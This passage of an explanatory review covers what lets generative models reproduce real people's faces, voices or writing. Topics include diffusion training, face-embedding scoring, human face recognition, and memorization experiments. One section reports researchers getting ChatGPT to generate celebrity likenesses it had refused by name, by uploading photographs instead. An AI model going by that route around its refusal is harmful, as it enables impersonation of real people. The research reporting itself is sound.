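# What determines which real people a generative model can convincingly reproduce

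## What it means for a model to reproduce a real person

Generative models produce new images, speech or text after learning statistical patterns from large collections of examples. Many of those examples show or record real people, and a model can sometimes reproduce one of these people well enough for others to recognise them. An image model given the name "Jodie Foster" will often return the actress's face, but given "Jolie Fuster" it returns a realistic portrait of a stranger. In *NAMESAKES*, Alper, Varadarajan and colleagues (2026) built more than a thousand such pairs of real names and similarly spelled invented ones to compare the faces that image models produce for them.

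A likeness is output that a recognition system, or people who know a real person, would take to show or sound like that person. Whether a model can produce one depends partly on frequency (the number of different training items that show or record the person) and duplication (the number of copies of the same item). It may also depend on distinctiveness (how far the person's features, name or style are from what is common in the data) and on how clearly the data connect the person with a name. A user who supplies photographs, recordings or texts does not have to rely on any of these factors.

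### How models learn from data paired with names

Image models of this type learn from pictures paired with captions. *How Many Images Does It Take?* (Verma, Rassin and colleagues, 2025) describes the open model Stable Diffusion as trained on LAION, a very large set of such pairs from Common Crawl, an archive of web pages. The model learns to link a name to a face because captions with that name repeatedly appear with pictures of that face, not because anyone gives it a list of people. The link is loose because a caption can mention someone who is not in the picture.

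Stable Diffusion is a diffusion model, which learns by removing noise. During training, a program takes an image x₀ (or a compressed version of it) and mixes it with random noise ε:

xₜ = √aₜ · x₀ + √(1 − aₜ) · ε

The number aₜ falls from nearly 1, where the image is almost clean, to nearly 0, where it is almost all noise. A neural network receives the noisy image, the noise level and the caption, and estimates the noise. Training adjusts the network to minimize the squared difference between this estimate and the true noise. To generate a picture, the program starts from pure noise and repeatedly subtracts part of the estimated noise until an image is left.

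The name matters most in the early steps, when the noisy picture contains almost no information about whose face it should become. A network trained with squared error would ideally predict an average of the training images that fit both the noisy picture and the caption. If thousands of varied training photographs are captioned with the name, that average already has the person's features, and the later steps sharpen them. If the name never occurred in training, the network relies on what it learned from similar captions, perhaps ones with the same first name or a surname from the same country. The later steps then sharpen a face of a likely gender and origin that belongs to no one in particular. Real networks only approximate the ideal average, but this is roughly why an unknown name produces a clear picture of a stranger instead of a blur.

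A language model assigns a probability to each possible next word, or piece of a word, and training raises the probability of the one that actually follows in the training text. A writer's name is part of that text, and when it appears above an article or beside a quotation, it changes the probabilities of the words after it. Other people wrote much of the text that mentions a well-known person, so a name can be common in the data while the person's own prose is scarce.

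Speech models learn to turn a transcript into sound by training on recordings of many speakers. Their datasets often identify speakers only by number, so a model trained on them does not learn to link a public figure's name to a voice. Many systems instead take the voice from a short recording that the user supplies with the transcript.

### Memorization, copying and fabrication

Identity memorization means that a model has learned a specific person's likeness and reproduces it in new scenes when given the person's name. Verbatim memorization means that a model reproduces a particular training item, such as a photograph or passage, almost exactly. Identity fabrication means that a model given an unknown name, such as "Jolie Fuster", invents a plausible person from cues like the gender or origin the name suggests.

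These definitions are easier to apply to film stars than to other people. If a model returns the same publicity photograph whenever a user types a certain name, the output is a likeness, because everyone who knows the person will recognise them. But only requests for new scenes can show whether the model has learned what the person looks like or has memorized one picture. If a request for the same person in profile, or in a kitchen, produces a stranger, the model has only memorized the picture.

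Shared names cause a different problem. Alper and colleagues give "Michael Jordan", the name of both a basketball player and a well-known machine-learning researcher, as an example of a case their method does not handle. A model that generates the player when given the name has memorized an identity, but this does not show whether it has also learned the researcher's face. His photographs may be in the training data under the same name, even though the model generates the player in response to it.

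A fabricated face can also resemble a real person by chance. Someone who knows that person may think the picture shows them, which makes it a likeness under the definition, even though the model has learned nothing about them. Generating more images with the same name helps distinguish chance from memorization, because a memorized name tends to give the same face each time, while a chance resemblance should disappear. This test can fail with models whose output varies little, because they may keep returning much the same generic face.

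A caricature can count as a likeness. Viewers may immediately recognise a cartoon with an enlarged chin even though face-recognition software finds no match, and under the definition, recognition by either is enough. If the model drew the cartoon from the name alone, in a new scene, it is also evidence of identity memorization. The same applies to a portrait with the right face but the wrong eye colour. Errors of detail lower the quality of a likeness but do not disqualify it, so any count of the people a model can reproduce depends on how accurate a likeness must be to count.

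### Supplied samples and refusals

A model that learned a person's likeness in training can reproduce it from the name alone. A model can also reproduce a likeness from photographs, recordings or texts that the user supplies, either as input or for further training. A finished picture does not show which method was used, but only the first method provides evidence of what the model learned from its original training data.

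Refusals can also be mistaken for an inability to reproduce someone. In *AI-generated images of familiar faces are indistinguishable from real photographs*, Kramer, Jones and colleagues (2025) asked ChatGPT for images of celebrities by name, and it declined. They then uploaded a photograph of each celebrity without the name and asked for a new image of the same person in another pose. ChatGPT usually produced one. It still refused for a few people, including Tom Hanks, which the researchers took as a sign that it had recognised the face. A test that counted every refusal as a failure would have classed all of these celebrities as people the system could not reproduce.

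The experiment does not show how much DALL·E, the image model ChatGPT used in that study, had learned about the celebrities in training, because the uploaded photograph supplied the face. Kramer and colleagues suspected that the model reproduced more famous people better because its training had included more pictures of them, but they based this only on informal impressions.

A refusal can also look like inability. ChatGPT processed the user's description before passing a version of it to DALL·E. If that version omits the person's name, the image model draws a generic face, even if it could have reproduced the person. Researchers who can run a model on their own computers, without a product's filters, avoid much of this difficulty. A model would actually be unable to link a name to a face if its developer deleted names from the captions before training, although a description might still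 produce the face.

### How researchers score a likeness

Looking at thousands of generated faces by eye is slow, so researchers use recognition networks. Such a network turns each face into an embedding, a list of numbers, so that lists from the same person lie close together. Voices and texts can have embeddings too. Verma and colleagues point out that general-purpose image networks work reasonably well on common objects but cannot reliably tell apart two similar faces, so they use networks made for faces. Alper and colleagues use a version of ArcFace, a face-recognition network, that produces 512 numbers per face.

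Cosine similarity measures how nearly two embeddings point in the same direction. For embeddings a and b, it is the sum of the products of their matching numbers, divided by the product of their lengths:

cos(a, b) = (a · b) / (|a| |b|)

The result is 1 for the same direction, 0 for directions at right angles and −1 for opposite ones. To score a name, Alper and colleagues generate k images (four, in their main tests), compute the cosine similarity of each to a real photograph of the person, and take the average:

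s = (e₁ · p + e₂ · p + … + eₖ · p) / k

Here p is the embedding of the photograph, and e₁ to eₖ are the embeddings of the generated images. All are scaled to length 1, so dividing by their lengths is unnecessary.

This example uses embeddings of three numbers instead of 512 to keep the calculation short. The photograph's embedding is (3, 4, 0). Its length is √(9 + 16) = 5, and dividing by 5 gives p = (0.6, 0.8, 0). Two models each produce three images from the person's name.

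| Image | Embedding | Similarity to p |
|---|---|---|
| Model A, first | (0.80, 0.60, 0.00) | 0.48 + 0.48 + 0 = 0.96 |
| Model A, second | (0.60, 0.64, 0.48) | 0.36 + 0.51 + 0 = 0.87 |
| Model A, third | (0.00, 0.80, 0.60) | 0 + 0.64 + 0 = 0.64 |
| Model B, first | (0.00, 0.60, 0.80) | 0 + 0.48 + 0 = 0.48 |
| Model B, second | (0.80, 0.00, 0.60) | 0.48 + 0 + 0 = 0.48 |
| Model B, third | (0.60, −0.80, 0.00) | 0.36 − 0.64 + 0 = −0.28 |

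In a hypothetical comparison, model A averages 0.82 and model B averages 0.23. Real scores are lower. For one celebrity in the NAMESAKES data, the more faithful images scored above 0.37 and generic faces scored below 0.07.

An average similarity score can mislead because one perfect image and three unrelated faces (1, 0, 0, 0) average 0.25, the same as four faint resemblances of 0.25 each. An exact copy of the reference photograph scores 1, so a high score alone doesn't show whether the model memorized that photograph verbatim or the person's identity.

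The score also only approximates human judgement. Alper and colleagues showed online raters a real photograph and a generated image for each of 100 celebrities, and collected nine ratings per pair on a five-point scale from "different person" to "same person". The ratings had a correlation of 0.56 with the automatic score, so the score accounted for a little under a third of the variation in them. The correlation was 0.74 for White celebrities and 0.36 for Asian celebrities, and 0.65 for men and 0.47 for women. A low score for an Asian woman is therefore weaker evidence that a model cannot reproduce her than the same score for a White man.

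### Familiar and unfamiliar viewers

People find it much harder to tell whether two pictures show the same person when they don't know the face. In *Variability in photos of the same face*, Jenkins, White and colleagues (2011) asked 20 British students to sort 40 shuffled photos from the internet by person. The photos showed two Dutch celebrities, 20 of each, but the students did not know either woman and were not told how many people to expect. They made a median of 7.5 piles, with a range of 3 to 16, and none arrived at the correct two. They rarely put both women in the same pile, but they split photos of the same woman across several piles. Twenty Dutch volunteers who knew both faces sorted the same photos into a median of two piles, and almost all did so perfectly.

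Ali and Chien (2025), in *Within-person face recognition strongly correlates with objective face processing assessments*, repeated the task with 73 adults and photographs of Taiwanese and Pakistani celebrities. Taiwanese participants made an average of 8.3 piles for the Pakistani faces and 2.8 for the Taiwanese ones. Pakistani participants made an average of 6.4 piles for the Taiwanese faces and 2.8 for the Pakistani ones. Both groups always sorted the unfamiliar faces first, so practice may explain some of the improvement. It is unlikely to explain most of it, because the pattern closely matches the Dutch result, where separate groups did the sorting.

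People also remember familiar faces better than unfamiliar ones. In *The influence of familiarity on memory for faces and mask wearing*, 44 participants tried to tell faces they had studied from new ones. Their average d′, a measure of this ability where 0 means guessing, was 1.10 for familiar faces and 0.54 for unfamiliar ones.

A rater who does not know the person may therefore reject a good likeness because the hair, lighting or age differs from the reference photograph. People who know a face accept far more variation. In another experiment, Jenkins and colleagues had 20 students rate 480 real photographs of 40 British celebrities for likeness on a seven-point scale, skipping any celebrity they did not know. Ratings varied between photographs of the same celebrity, and this was true for every celebrity. Celebrities whom more students knew also received higher average ratings, with a correlation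 of 0.95. The researchers propose that exposure to a face widens the range of images people accept as showing it.

Fame can raise a model's measured success in two ways. Famous people have more pictures in the training data, and viewers may also be more willing to accept generated images of them as good likenesses. A study in which likeness ratings rise with fame therefore cannot attribute the whole rise to the model unless it accounts for the second effect, for instance by also scoring the same images with a recognition network.

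"Convincing" can also mean that viewers take a generated picture for a real photograph. Familiarity with the person helps viewers tell the difference surprisingly little. Kramer and colleagues showed 115 people a mixture of real photographs and ChatGPT images of 100 celebrities, with the name on screen. They were right 52% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. In the researchers' statistical model, the estimated chance of spotting a generated image was 34% for viewers least familiar with the celebrity and 29% for those most familiar. Familiar viewers were better only at accepting the real photographs, 79% against 59%. In a separate experiment, placing two photographs labelled as real beside the image raised the detection of generated images to 56%. Without the labels, any of the three pictures might have been generated, and viewers found the generated one about as often as chance would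 predict.

So close friends are the better judges of whether a picture looks like someone, and not necessarily of whether a camera took it.

### Why distinctive faces are easier to recognise

Some faces are easier to recognise than others even when viewers know them equally well. *Face-space* (Valentine, Lewis and Hills, 2014) reviews a model that the psychologist Tim Valentine proposed in 1991 to explain this. In the model, each face is a point in a space with many dimensions, such as the width of the face or the distance between the eyes, and similar faces lie close together. Most faces cluster around the average, while distinctive ones lie further out and have fewer neighbours. A viewer always places a face with some error. A small error can match a typical face to the wrong person, but the right person is probably still the nearest match for a distinctive one.

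Much of the evidence relies on ratings of distinctiveness. Valentine (1999) explains in *Face-Space Models of Face Recognition* that researchers ask people to rate from 1 to 7 how easy each face would be to spot in a crowd, then average the answers. Valentine and Bruce (1986) chose distinctive and typical celebrities whom people had rated as equally familiar, mixed them with strangers, and asked participants to press a button for "familiar" or "unfamiliar". Participants responded faster to the distinctive celebrities. When the task was to tell faces from jumbled faces, they responded faster to typical faces. Greater attention to distinctive faces could explain the first result but not the second. *The role of expansion and adaptability of face-space for individual differences* (2025) also found that people detected typical faces as faces more quickly, though the difference was smaller.

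Other researchers tested whether faces rated as distinctive lie further from the average. Bruce, Burton and Dench (1994) measured 89 male and 86 female faces and added up how far each face's measurements departed from the mean. With the hair covered, this total correlated with rated distinctiveness at up to 0.56 for men and 0.38 for women. These correlations clearly support the idea, but they leave most of the variation to skin, marks and other features the measurements missed. Johnston, Milne, Williams and Hosie (1997) collected similarity ratings for all 630 pairs of 36 faces and used them to construct a space. The 18 distinctive faces lay significantly further from the centre than the 18 typical ones, whether the space had two dimensions or six.

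The model implies that the faces people remember best are also the ones they least often falsely recognise, but Bruce and colleagues found no correlation between the two. Distinctive faces may be easy to recognise and also easy to mistake for ones seen before. *The effects of acute alcohol intoxication on the cognitive mechanisms* reports that in one group that had drunk only tonic water, participants wrongly recognised 54% of new distinctive faces and 35% of new ordinary ones.

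Distinctiveness also depends on the population viewers compare a face with. Valentine and colleagues argue that people learn the dimensions that best separate the faces around them, so faces from an unfamiliar ethnic group seem to crowd together. By contrast, a well-known face may occupy an enlarged region of the space even when it is close to the average, according to *How familiarity warps representation in the face space*. If so, the advantages of fame and distinctiveness partly overlap, because fame can make an ordinary face more distinctive.

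Caricature can help test whether identity depends on a face's direction from the average or its distance from other faces, because it moves a face directly away from the average. If the average face is at the origin, doubling the vector (0.6, 0.8, 0) to (1.2, 1.6, 0) moves the face a distance of 1 but leaves the cosine similarity between the two versions at 1. Under a theory based on direction, both versions have the same identity, one more pronounced than the other, while a theory based on distance must explain the caricature's effect by its greater distance from everyone else. Rhodes (1998), in *Coding spatial variations in faces and simple shapes*, concluded that caricatures are effective because they are distinctive. However, researchers dispute whether caricatures are easier to recognize than accurate images. The advantage appears mainly with line drawings or brief glimpses, and some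 later experiments found none.

These findings apply to how people recognise generated pictures, but not to how well a model draws them. People may recognise a rough picture of an unusual face where they would miss an equally rough picture of an ordinary one, because fewer other faces resemble it. For the model, an unusual face could be easier or harder to reproduce. Its features may stand out in training, but the data also contain fewer similar faces from which the model could learn to draw them.

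## How repetition and rarity affect memorization in theory and in training experiments

A diffusion model that minimized its training error perfectly could only reproduce its training images. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Generalization of Diffusion Models Arises with a Balanced Representation Space*, give a formula for the average of training images that such a model would predict from a noisy picture, leaving captions aside:

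f(y) = (w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ) / (w₁ + w₂ + … + wₙ), where wᵢ = exp(−|y − xᵢ|² / 2σ²)

Here y is the noisy picture, x₁ to xₙ are the training images and σ is the amount of noise. Training images closer to the noisy picture get more weight, and this effect becomes stronger as the noise falls. Suppose each image is a single number, the training set is 0 and 10, and the noisy picture is 4. With σ = 10, the weights are 0.92 and 0.84 and the average is 4.75, a blend of the two. With σ = 1, almost all the weight goes to the nearer image and the average is less than 0.001. Generation runs from high noise to low noise, so it ends on a training image.

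Bonnaire, Urfin and colleagues (2025) point out in *Why Diffusion Models Don't Memorize* that, in theory, more data does not prevent memorization unless the number of images grows exponentially with the number of pixels. Researchers have recovered some training photographs from released models, but real models mostly produce new images. To find out why, Bonnaire and colleagues trained models on between 128 and 32,768 small greyscale photographs of celebrity faces from the CelebA dataset and tested the output throughout training. They counted a generated image as memorized if its distance to the nearest training image was less than a third of its distance to the second nearest.

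A model with 4 million parameters (the adjustable numbers in a network) began to produce good faces after about 100,000 training steps, whatever the size of the dataset. Copies of training images appeared only later, after about 300 steps per image in the dataset. At that rate, a model trained on 2,000 photographs would start copying after about 600,000 steps, and one trained on 10,000 after about 3 million. A developer can get good new faces without copies by stopping training after good faces appear and before copying starts.

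This happens because neural networks tend to learn smooth functions before irregular ones. At low noise, the exact average jumps sharply from one training image to the next, so the network first learns a smoother approximation that describes faces in general and takes much longer to fit the jumps. The delay grew in proportion to the dataset even when every training step used all the images, so it is not simply due to the network seeing each image less often in a larger dataset. Wider networks learned both the approximation and the jumps sooner, but a network with too few parameters for its dataset never fits the jumps.

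These models were trained without captions, and the researchers looked for copies of photographs, so the results concern verbatim memorization. They show when copying begins in a dataset as a whole, but not which photographs a model copies first.

### Why accurate learning can require memorizing rare cases

Feldman (2019) argued in *Does Learning Require Memorization?* that a model can be less accurate if it ignores odd cases and keeps to the general pattern. The argument concerns classifiers, which assign a label such as "bird" to an image.

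Each label covers many groups of images. For example, photographs of birds show different species, in close-up, in foliage or in the sky. A few of these groups are common and very many are rare, a pattern known as a long tail. In a training set of n images, some rare groups appear only once. If the model can't infer the label of that one image from the rest of the data, it must memorize it to label other images of the same group correctly. Memorizing the image helps if its group makes up around 1/n of all images, because more of them will probably appear later, but it is useless if the image is an outlier that will hardly ever recur. The model can't distinguish these cases from a single image, so it has to memorize both to be accurate. In a long-tailed distribution, the rare groups that do recur together make up enough of the data to meaningfully affect accuracy.

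Feldman defines the memorization of a training example i as the difference between two probabilities:

mem(i) = P(correct label for i after training with i) − P(correct label for i after training without i)

If a model labels a picture of an unusual bird correctly 95% of the time when the picture is in its training data and 20% of the time when it isn't, the picture's memorization score is 0.75. A typical picture that the model would label correctly without training on it scores close to 0, even if the model fits it perfectly.

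Feldman used a Zipf distribution to estimate how much not memorizing raises a learner's error rate. In this distribution, the second most common group is half as frequent as the most common, the third is a third as frequent, and so on. With 50,000 groups and n = 50,000 training examples, about 17% of the examples are the only one from their group. Each of these that the learner fails to fit adds at least 0.47/n to its expected error rate. Feldman estimated that a learner that does not fit them well has an error rate about 7 percentage points above the best possible, which is about 15% with ten equally common labels.

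The argument assumes that a learner cannot guess the label of a rare group without seeing an example, and that memorizing one example improves its predictions for the rest of the group. Some evidence supports it. Differentially private training limits how much any single example can affect a model, which prevents the model from memorizing individual labels. In results that Feldman cites, this kind of training lowered accuracy from 99.2% to 98% on handwritten digits and from 92.8% to 82.7% on photographs of house numbers. Other work found that most of the examples such models get wrong are unusual. Feldman and Zhang later removed memorized examples from training sets, and accuracy fell significantly. *Memorizing Long-tail Data Can Help Generalization Through Composition* (2025) suggests that memorizing rare examples can also help a model combine rare features. However, *Trustworthy Machine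 Learning via Memorization and the Granular Long-Tail* (2025), a survey of this research, considers it unclear how far the theoretical results extend to typical datasets.

A person with one photograph in a dataset seems similar to one of Feldman's single examples, although an image model would have to memorize a face, not just a label as a classifier does. Feldman's argument also describes what the most accurate learner would do, and a real model may lack the capacity to do it.

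### Whether rare or common images are memorized first

Researchers have made three conflicting predictions about which training items a generative model memorizes first. One is that it memorizes outliers first, because once it has learned the general pattern, unusual items cause most of the remaining error and so drive most of the further training. Another is that it memorizes common-looking items first, because it also learns their features from many other items. The third is that rarity makes no difference and the model starts to copy all its training data at about the same time. Aparicio Rodriguez, Borovykh and colleagues (2026) tested these predictions in *Diffusion Models Preferentially Memorize Prototypical Examples*.

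It is hard to measure exactly how common a photograph's contents are, so the experiments began with artificial data from the Random Hierarchy Model, a set of rules for building strings of symbols in layers, much as a scene consists of objects and objects consist of parts. A starting symbol becomes a pair of symbols, each of those becomes another pair, and after four rounds the string has 16 symbols. Each symbol can become any of four permitted pairs. The rules allow about 6.4 billion strings, and the training set contained 20,000, all different.

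To make some strings rarer than others, the researchers gave the four options in one layer unequal probabilities. If these are proportional to 1, 1/2, 1/3 and 1/4, they equal 0.48, 0.24, 0.16 and 0.12. The second round has two symbols to replace, so a string that uses the most common option twice is 16 times as probable as one that uses the least common option twice. Both strings still occur at most once in the training set.

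The researchers trained diffusion models with 25 million and 409 million parameters, and generated 100,000 strings at each of many points during training. They defined a training string's time to memorization as the first point at which it appeared in this output. On average, more probable strings appeared earlier. Since no string occurred twice in the training data, removing duplicates could not have prevented this. The one exception was when the unequal probabilities applied to the first round, where common strings did not clearly appear earlier than rare ones. Datasets with more rare strings also took longer to memorize.

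The models copied fragments before they copied whole strings. Some fragments will match the training data by chance, so the researchers estimated the excess:

λ = (P_model − P_fair) / (1 − P_fair)

P_model is the share of generated fragments that occur in the training set, and P_fair is the share expected from a model that follows the rules and copies nothing. If P_model is 60% and P_fair is 20%, λ is 0.5. In the experiments, λ rose before any complete copies appeared, and it rose fastest for fragments built with the most common options. As copying began, the models produced too many common fragments and too few rare ones.

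The result was similar for faces. Aparicio Rodriguez and colleagues trained a model with 109 million parameters on 10,000 CelebA photographs and generated 50,000 images at each checkpoint. CelebA labels every photograph for 40 attributes, such as "bald" or "wearing lipstick", and the team used 38 of them to estimate how probable each photograph's combination was, allowing for attributes that tend to occur together. On average, the model copied photographs with common combinations earlier in training. The share of its output that counted as copies, by the criterion of Bonnaire and colleagues, reached 29.2%. For a model trained on only 1,000 photographs, that share reached 98% and the trend was much the same, except for a slight upturn that was absent from the artificial data.

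The attribute score can class a photograph as common even when the face is unusual. For example, a young woman with brown hair and lipstick may have proportions that place her far from the average in Valentine's face-space. The score also describes a photograph rather than a person, so the same actor can be common bareheaded and rare in a hat. Because nobody prompted these models with names, the test measured verbatim memorization, not identity memorization.

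Studies of language models seem to point the other way. Aparicio Rodriguez et al. cite three studies (Carlini et al., Aerni et al. and Morris et al.) in which rare or unusual text was over-represented among memorized text, and a fourth (Speicher et al.) in which models began to memorize less predictable strings earlier.

Different definitions of memorization probably explain some of the disagreement. Studies of text often count a passage as memorized when a model reproduces a certain length of it word for word, and some try to exclude what the model could have written anyway. Common phrases then count for little, while a random-looking string still counts because it can only come from memory. Feldman's definition has the same effect because it subtracts what a model can do without the example. The time to memorization doesn't subtract this. That hardly matters in the artificial data, where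 even a common string would turn up by chance only once in several thousand batches of 100,000. It matters more when comparing those results with text, because a model can easily produce a common sentence without copying it from a particular source.

Prompts may matter more than definitions. Researchers usually test a language model with a prompt, often the opening words of the passage, and an unusual opening leaves few plausible continuations. The diffusion models had no prompt, so a training image could appear only if the model gave it a noticeable share of the total probability. A name is also a prompt, so a model that almost never generates a photograph unprompted might still produce it when a user types the name from its caption. The CelebA result is therefore weak evidence that people with unusual features are harder to reproduce by name.

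The architecture could also matter, and Aparicio Rodriguez and colleagues leave open whether models that predict the next word also favor common features. Separating these explanations would require training both kinds of model on the same strings and applying one definition to both.

### Experiments that plant copies in the training data

Researchers can plant images in a training set to control both how unusual an image is and how often it occurs. In *From Modes to Memories*, López Amado, Fumero and Locatello (2026) did this with CIFAR-10, a training set of 50,000 tiny photographs of animals and vehicles, by repeating 64 of the photographs: eight of them twice, eight 8 times, and so on up to 800 times. Of 50,000 images the trained model generated, 16,605, or about a third, were copies of a repeated photograph. If the repeats were added to the other photographs rather than replacing some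 of them, the 64 photographs made up about a fifth of the training items.

A model may also store a photograph without generating it. To test for this, the researchers gave the network a photograph, held the noise level fixed and repeatedly fed the output back in. A stored photograph stays much the same, while others change more. A photograph's critical scale is the highest noise level at which it stays much the same. The median was 0.137 for photographs outside the training set, 0.142 for those that occurred in it once, and between 1.04 and 1.43 for those that occurred at least 8 times. Increasing the number of copies from 8 to 800 raised the median by only 38%.

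Theory predicts this levelling off. In a simplified case where an image has a single neighbour at distance d and makes up a small share θ of the data, the critical scale is about

d / √(2 ln(1/θ))

Doubling the distance doubles the critical scale. By this formula, going from 8 copies to 800 in a dataset of this size should raise the critical scale by about 40%, close to the measured figure. So the first few copies matter most, and an image far from all others needs fewer copies to be memorized.

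A second experiment tested the effect of distance. The researchers added 1 to 32 copies of other images to 10,000 CIFAR-10 photographs. These ranged from similar photographs to house numbers and coloured handwritten digits, which look nothing like the rest. Planted images of every type appeared among 100,000 generated images only if there were about 8 copies or more. The critical scale revealed handwritten digits with just one copy, house numbers with at least 4, and similar photographs with at least 8. Among planted images that the model never generated, the critical scale detected 88.2% of the handwritten digits and 25.6% of the photographs most like the rest, with a false-positive rate of 5%.

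This may partly reconcile the first two predictions about rarity. A model can store an outlier after training on very few copies, but it rarely generates the outlier because the outlier makes up so little of the data. A researcher who looks for copies in unprompted output will therefore tend to miss stored outliers, and may conclude that the model memorizes common-looking images first.

In *Filtering Memorization from Parameter-Space in Diffusion Models*, Yu, Yang and colleagues (2026) planted copies of faces and drawings in small datasets, repeating 50 images 50 times each in every dataset. They then fine-tuned two versions of Stable Diffusion, training the finished models further on these datasets. They compared the output with the planted images using a copy-detection network, which gives near-identical pictures scores close to 1, and repeated the training after removing duplicates.

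| Images | Model | Similarity with repeats | Similarity after removing duplicates |
|---|---|---|---|
| CelebA-HQ, celebrity faces | Stable Diffusion 1.5 | 0.93 | 0.53 |
| CelebA-HQ, celebrity faces | SDXL | 0.84 | 0.56 |
| Pokémon characters | Stable Diffusion 1.5 | 0.76 | 0.65 |
| Pokémon characters | SDXL | 0.74 | 0.63 |
| LAION-Art, artworks | Stable Diffusion 1.5 | 0.83 | 0.71 |
| LAION-Art, artworks | SDXL | 0.79 | 0.73 |

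Yu and colleagues treat scores around 0.5 as a sign that memorization is unlikely. Removing duplicates brought the scores for faces close to that level, but the scores for characters and artworks stayed well above it. Those two datasets contained only about 800 and 1,000 images, and small datasets encourage copying even without repeats. The scores compare the output with particular pictures, so the lower scores for faces show that the models copied fewer photographs, but the models could still have been able to reproduce the celebrities' likenesses.

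### Why different photographs teach more than copies

A model trained on copies of one photograph learns to reproduce that photograph, but from different photographs of a person it can learn what the person looks like. Suppose two numbers describe each photograph, one for the face and one for the background. If the model trains on three copies of (5, 1), it reduces its error by reproducing the background as well as the face. The photographs (5, 1), (5, 4) and (5, 9) have only the face in common. If all three carry the same name, the model reduces its error most by linking the name to the 5 and letting the background vary.

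Zhang and colleagues proved something similar for a much simpler, two-layer network. If a group of training images consists of copies of one image, the network can store that image, multiplied by a constant, in its weights. If a group contains many different images, the network can instead store their average and the main ways in which they differ, and use these to produce new members of the group. One network can do both for different parts of its data. When the researchers trained such a network on five CelebA photographs, the five faces were visible in its weights, but with 10,000 photographs, the weights held general features of faces.

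The proof requires well-separated groups, and it shows that such a solution exists but not that training always finds it. The groups also don't necessarily correspond to individual people. Two photographs of one woman, in profile at night and facing the camera in daylight, may have less in common than photographs of two different women in the same pose. In a model trained with captions, a shared name probably helps to group photographs of the same person.

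Language models allow a more direct test, because researchers can invent people who appear nowhere else in the data. For *Physics of Language Models*, Allen-Zhu and Li (2023) invented 100,000 people with random birth dates, birth cities, universities, subjects and employers, and wrote a six-sentence biography of each from templates. They trained models on the biographies, then on questions and answers about half of the people, and tested the models on the other half.

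With one fixed biography per person, a model could recite the texts almost perfectly but answered only 9.7% of the test questions correctly. With five biographies per person that differed in both wording and sentence order, it answered 96.6% correctly. Varying only the wording gave 41%, and varying only the sentence order gave 70%. More repetition did not make up for the lack of variety, as even a larger model trained 1,350 times on each person's only biography failed the test.

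The researchers found the reason by training a simple classifier to read facts from the network's internal state. After the model trained on fixed biographies, the classifier identified a person's employer from the state just after the name only about 2% of the time, close to guessing. It succeeded only at the word just before the employer, because the model had linked the employer to the preceding sentences rather than to the name. After the model trained on varied biographies, the classifier almost always identified the employer from the name alone. A model trained on fixed biographies is like an image model that has memorized one photograph of a person.

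Varied biographies were not always necessary. When Allen-Zhu and Li included questions about half of the people in training from the start, the model correctly answered 86.6% of questions about the other half, even though each person had only one biography. Giving some people varied biographies also improved answers about people who had only one. Data about celebrities may therefore help a model learn to connect less famous names with facts. However, these experiments tested facts such as birth dates, which are much easier to put into a few words than an appearance or a writing style.

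### Storage capacity and learning thresholds

A model can store only a limited amount of information, so what it stores about one person leaves less room for other people and everything else in the training data. In a later part of *Physics of Language Models*, Allen-Zhu and Li (2024) trained models on facts about up to 20 million invented people and measured how many bits of that information the models stored. A bit is the information in the answer to a yes-or-no question when both answers are equally likely. Models stored about 2 bits per parameter when each fact appeared 1,000 times in training, and about 1 bit per parameter when it appeared 100 times.

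They then added seven times as much useless text. Capacity for the useful facts fell by a factor of 20 with 100 exposures to each fact, and by much less with more exposures. *Scaling Latent Reasoning via Looped Language Models* (2025), which uses biographies of the same kind, puts the information about each person at 47.6 bits, excluding the name. One can use these figures to estimate how many such biographies a model with 100 million parameters could store.

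| Times the model meets each fact | Useless text | Bits per parameter | Approximate number of people |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | None | 2 | 4.2 million |
| 100 | None | 1 | 2.1 million |
| 1,000 | Seven times as much | 0.77 | 1.6 million |
| 300 | Seven times as much | 0.33 | 700,000 |
| 100 | Seven times as much | 0.05 | 105,000 |

Useless text therefore most harms what a model learns about people who appear rarely. Adding a special symbol to the start of each useful text reduced the loss from 20-fold to twofold, and Allen-Zhu and Li suggest that a web address such as Wikipedia's could have the same effect. A model's design also matters more when there are few exposures. With 1,000 exposures, all the designs they tested stored about 2 bits per parameter, but with 100, some stored 1.3 times less than others. *Physics of Language Models* (2025), another part of the series, compares designs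 at 100 exposures for this reason.

In more realistic data, the decline can be abrupt. Gu, Lyu and colleagues (2025), in *Data Mixing Can Induce Phase Transitions in Knowledge Acquisition*, mixed invented biographies with ordinary web text and trained models with between 14 million and 6.9 billion parameters. A 410-million-parameter model trained on biographies of 1.28 million people recalled almost nothing when biographies made up 30% of the training text, but about 80% of the facts when they made up 40%. At a fixed share, small models learned almost nothing and models above a certain size learned most of the facts.

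Below the threshold, longer training barely helped. A model with 70 million parameters was trained on text that was one-fifth biographies. Its training covered each of 320,000 people about 3,000 times, yet it recalled almost none of the facts about them. So the number of exposures alone does not determine whether a model learns about someone.

Gu and colleagues explain this by how a model with limited capacity can best reduce its total error. Storing a fact reduces the error in proportion to f, the share of the training text in which the fact occurs. The same capacity could instead improve predictions of ordinary web text, but this benefit shrinks as models grow. A fact is worth storing only when f exceeds a threshold:

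f_threshold ∝ 1 / M^(α + 1)

M is the model's capacity, which the researchers take to be proportional to its number of parameters, and α is how quickly the error on web text falls as M grows. They measured α as 0.283, which predicts an exponent of 1.283. In an experiment with 10,000 people who appeared at different frequencies, the exponent was 1.152. With that exponent, a model ten times larger could learn facts that are roughly 14 times rarer.

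How far the long-tail argument applies depends on the learner's capacity. A learner with enough capacity becomes more accurate by memorizing rare cases, but a smaller one does better to leave out the rarest and use that capacity for something else. If image models behave similarly, the imitation threshold (the estimated number of training images above which a model starts to reproduce a person recognisably) will depend on the model's size and the rest of its training data.

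The evidence from real text is less direct. Gu and colleagues tested publicly available models on questions about subjects with Wikipedia pages, using page views as a rough measure of how often each subject appears in training data. Within the Llama 2, Qwen 2.5 and Gemma 2 families, larger models could generally answer reliably about less popular subjects than smaller ones could. Real facts differ in how hard they are to learn, so each may have its own threshold. A model's overall knowledge of people may therefore grow more smoothly than it did with the invented biographies.

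Competition for space also means that removing people from a dataset can increase the number a model learns about. Gu and colleagues began with a setting in which the 410-million-parameter model had learned almost nothing about 1.28 million people, then removed half of them and let the rest appear more often. The model then recalled 37% of the facts about the original 1.28 million, although half of those people were absent from its training data. When the researchers kept 62.5% of the people instead, each one appeared too rarely to be learned, and recall was almost zero.

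## Counting the training images behind a recognisable face or art style

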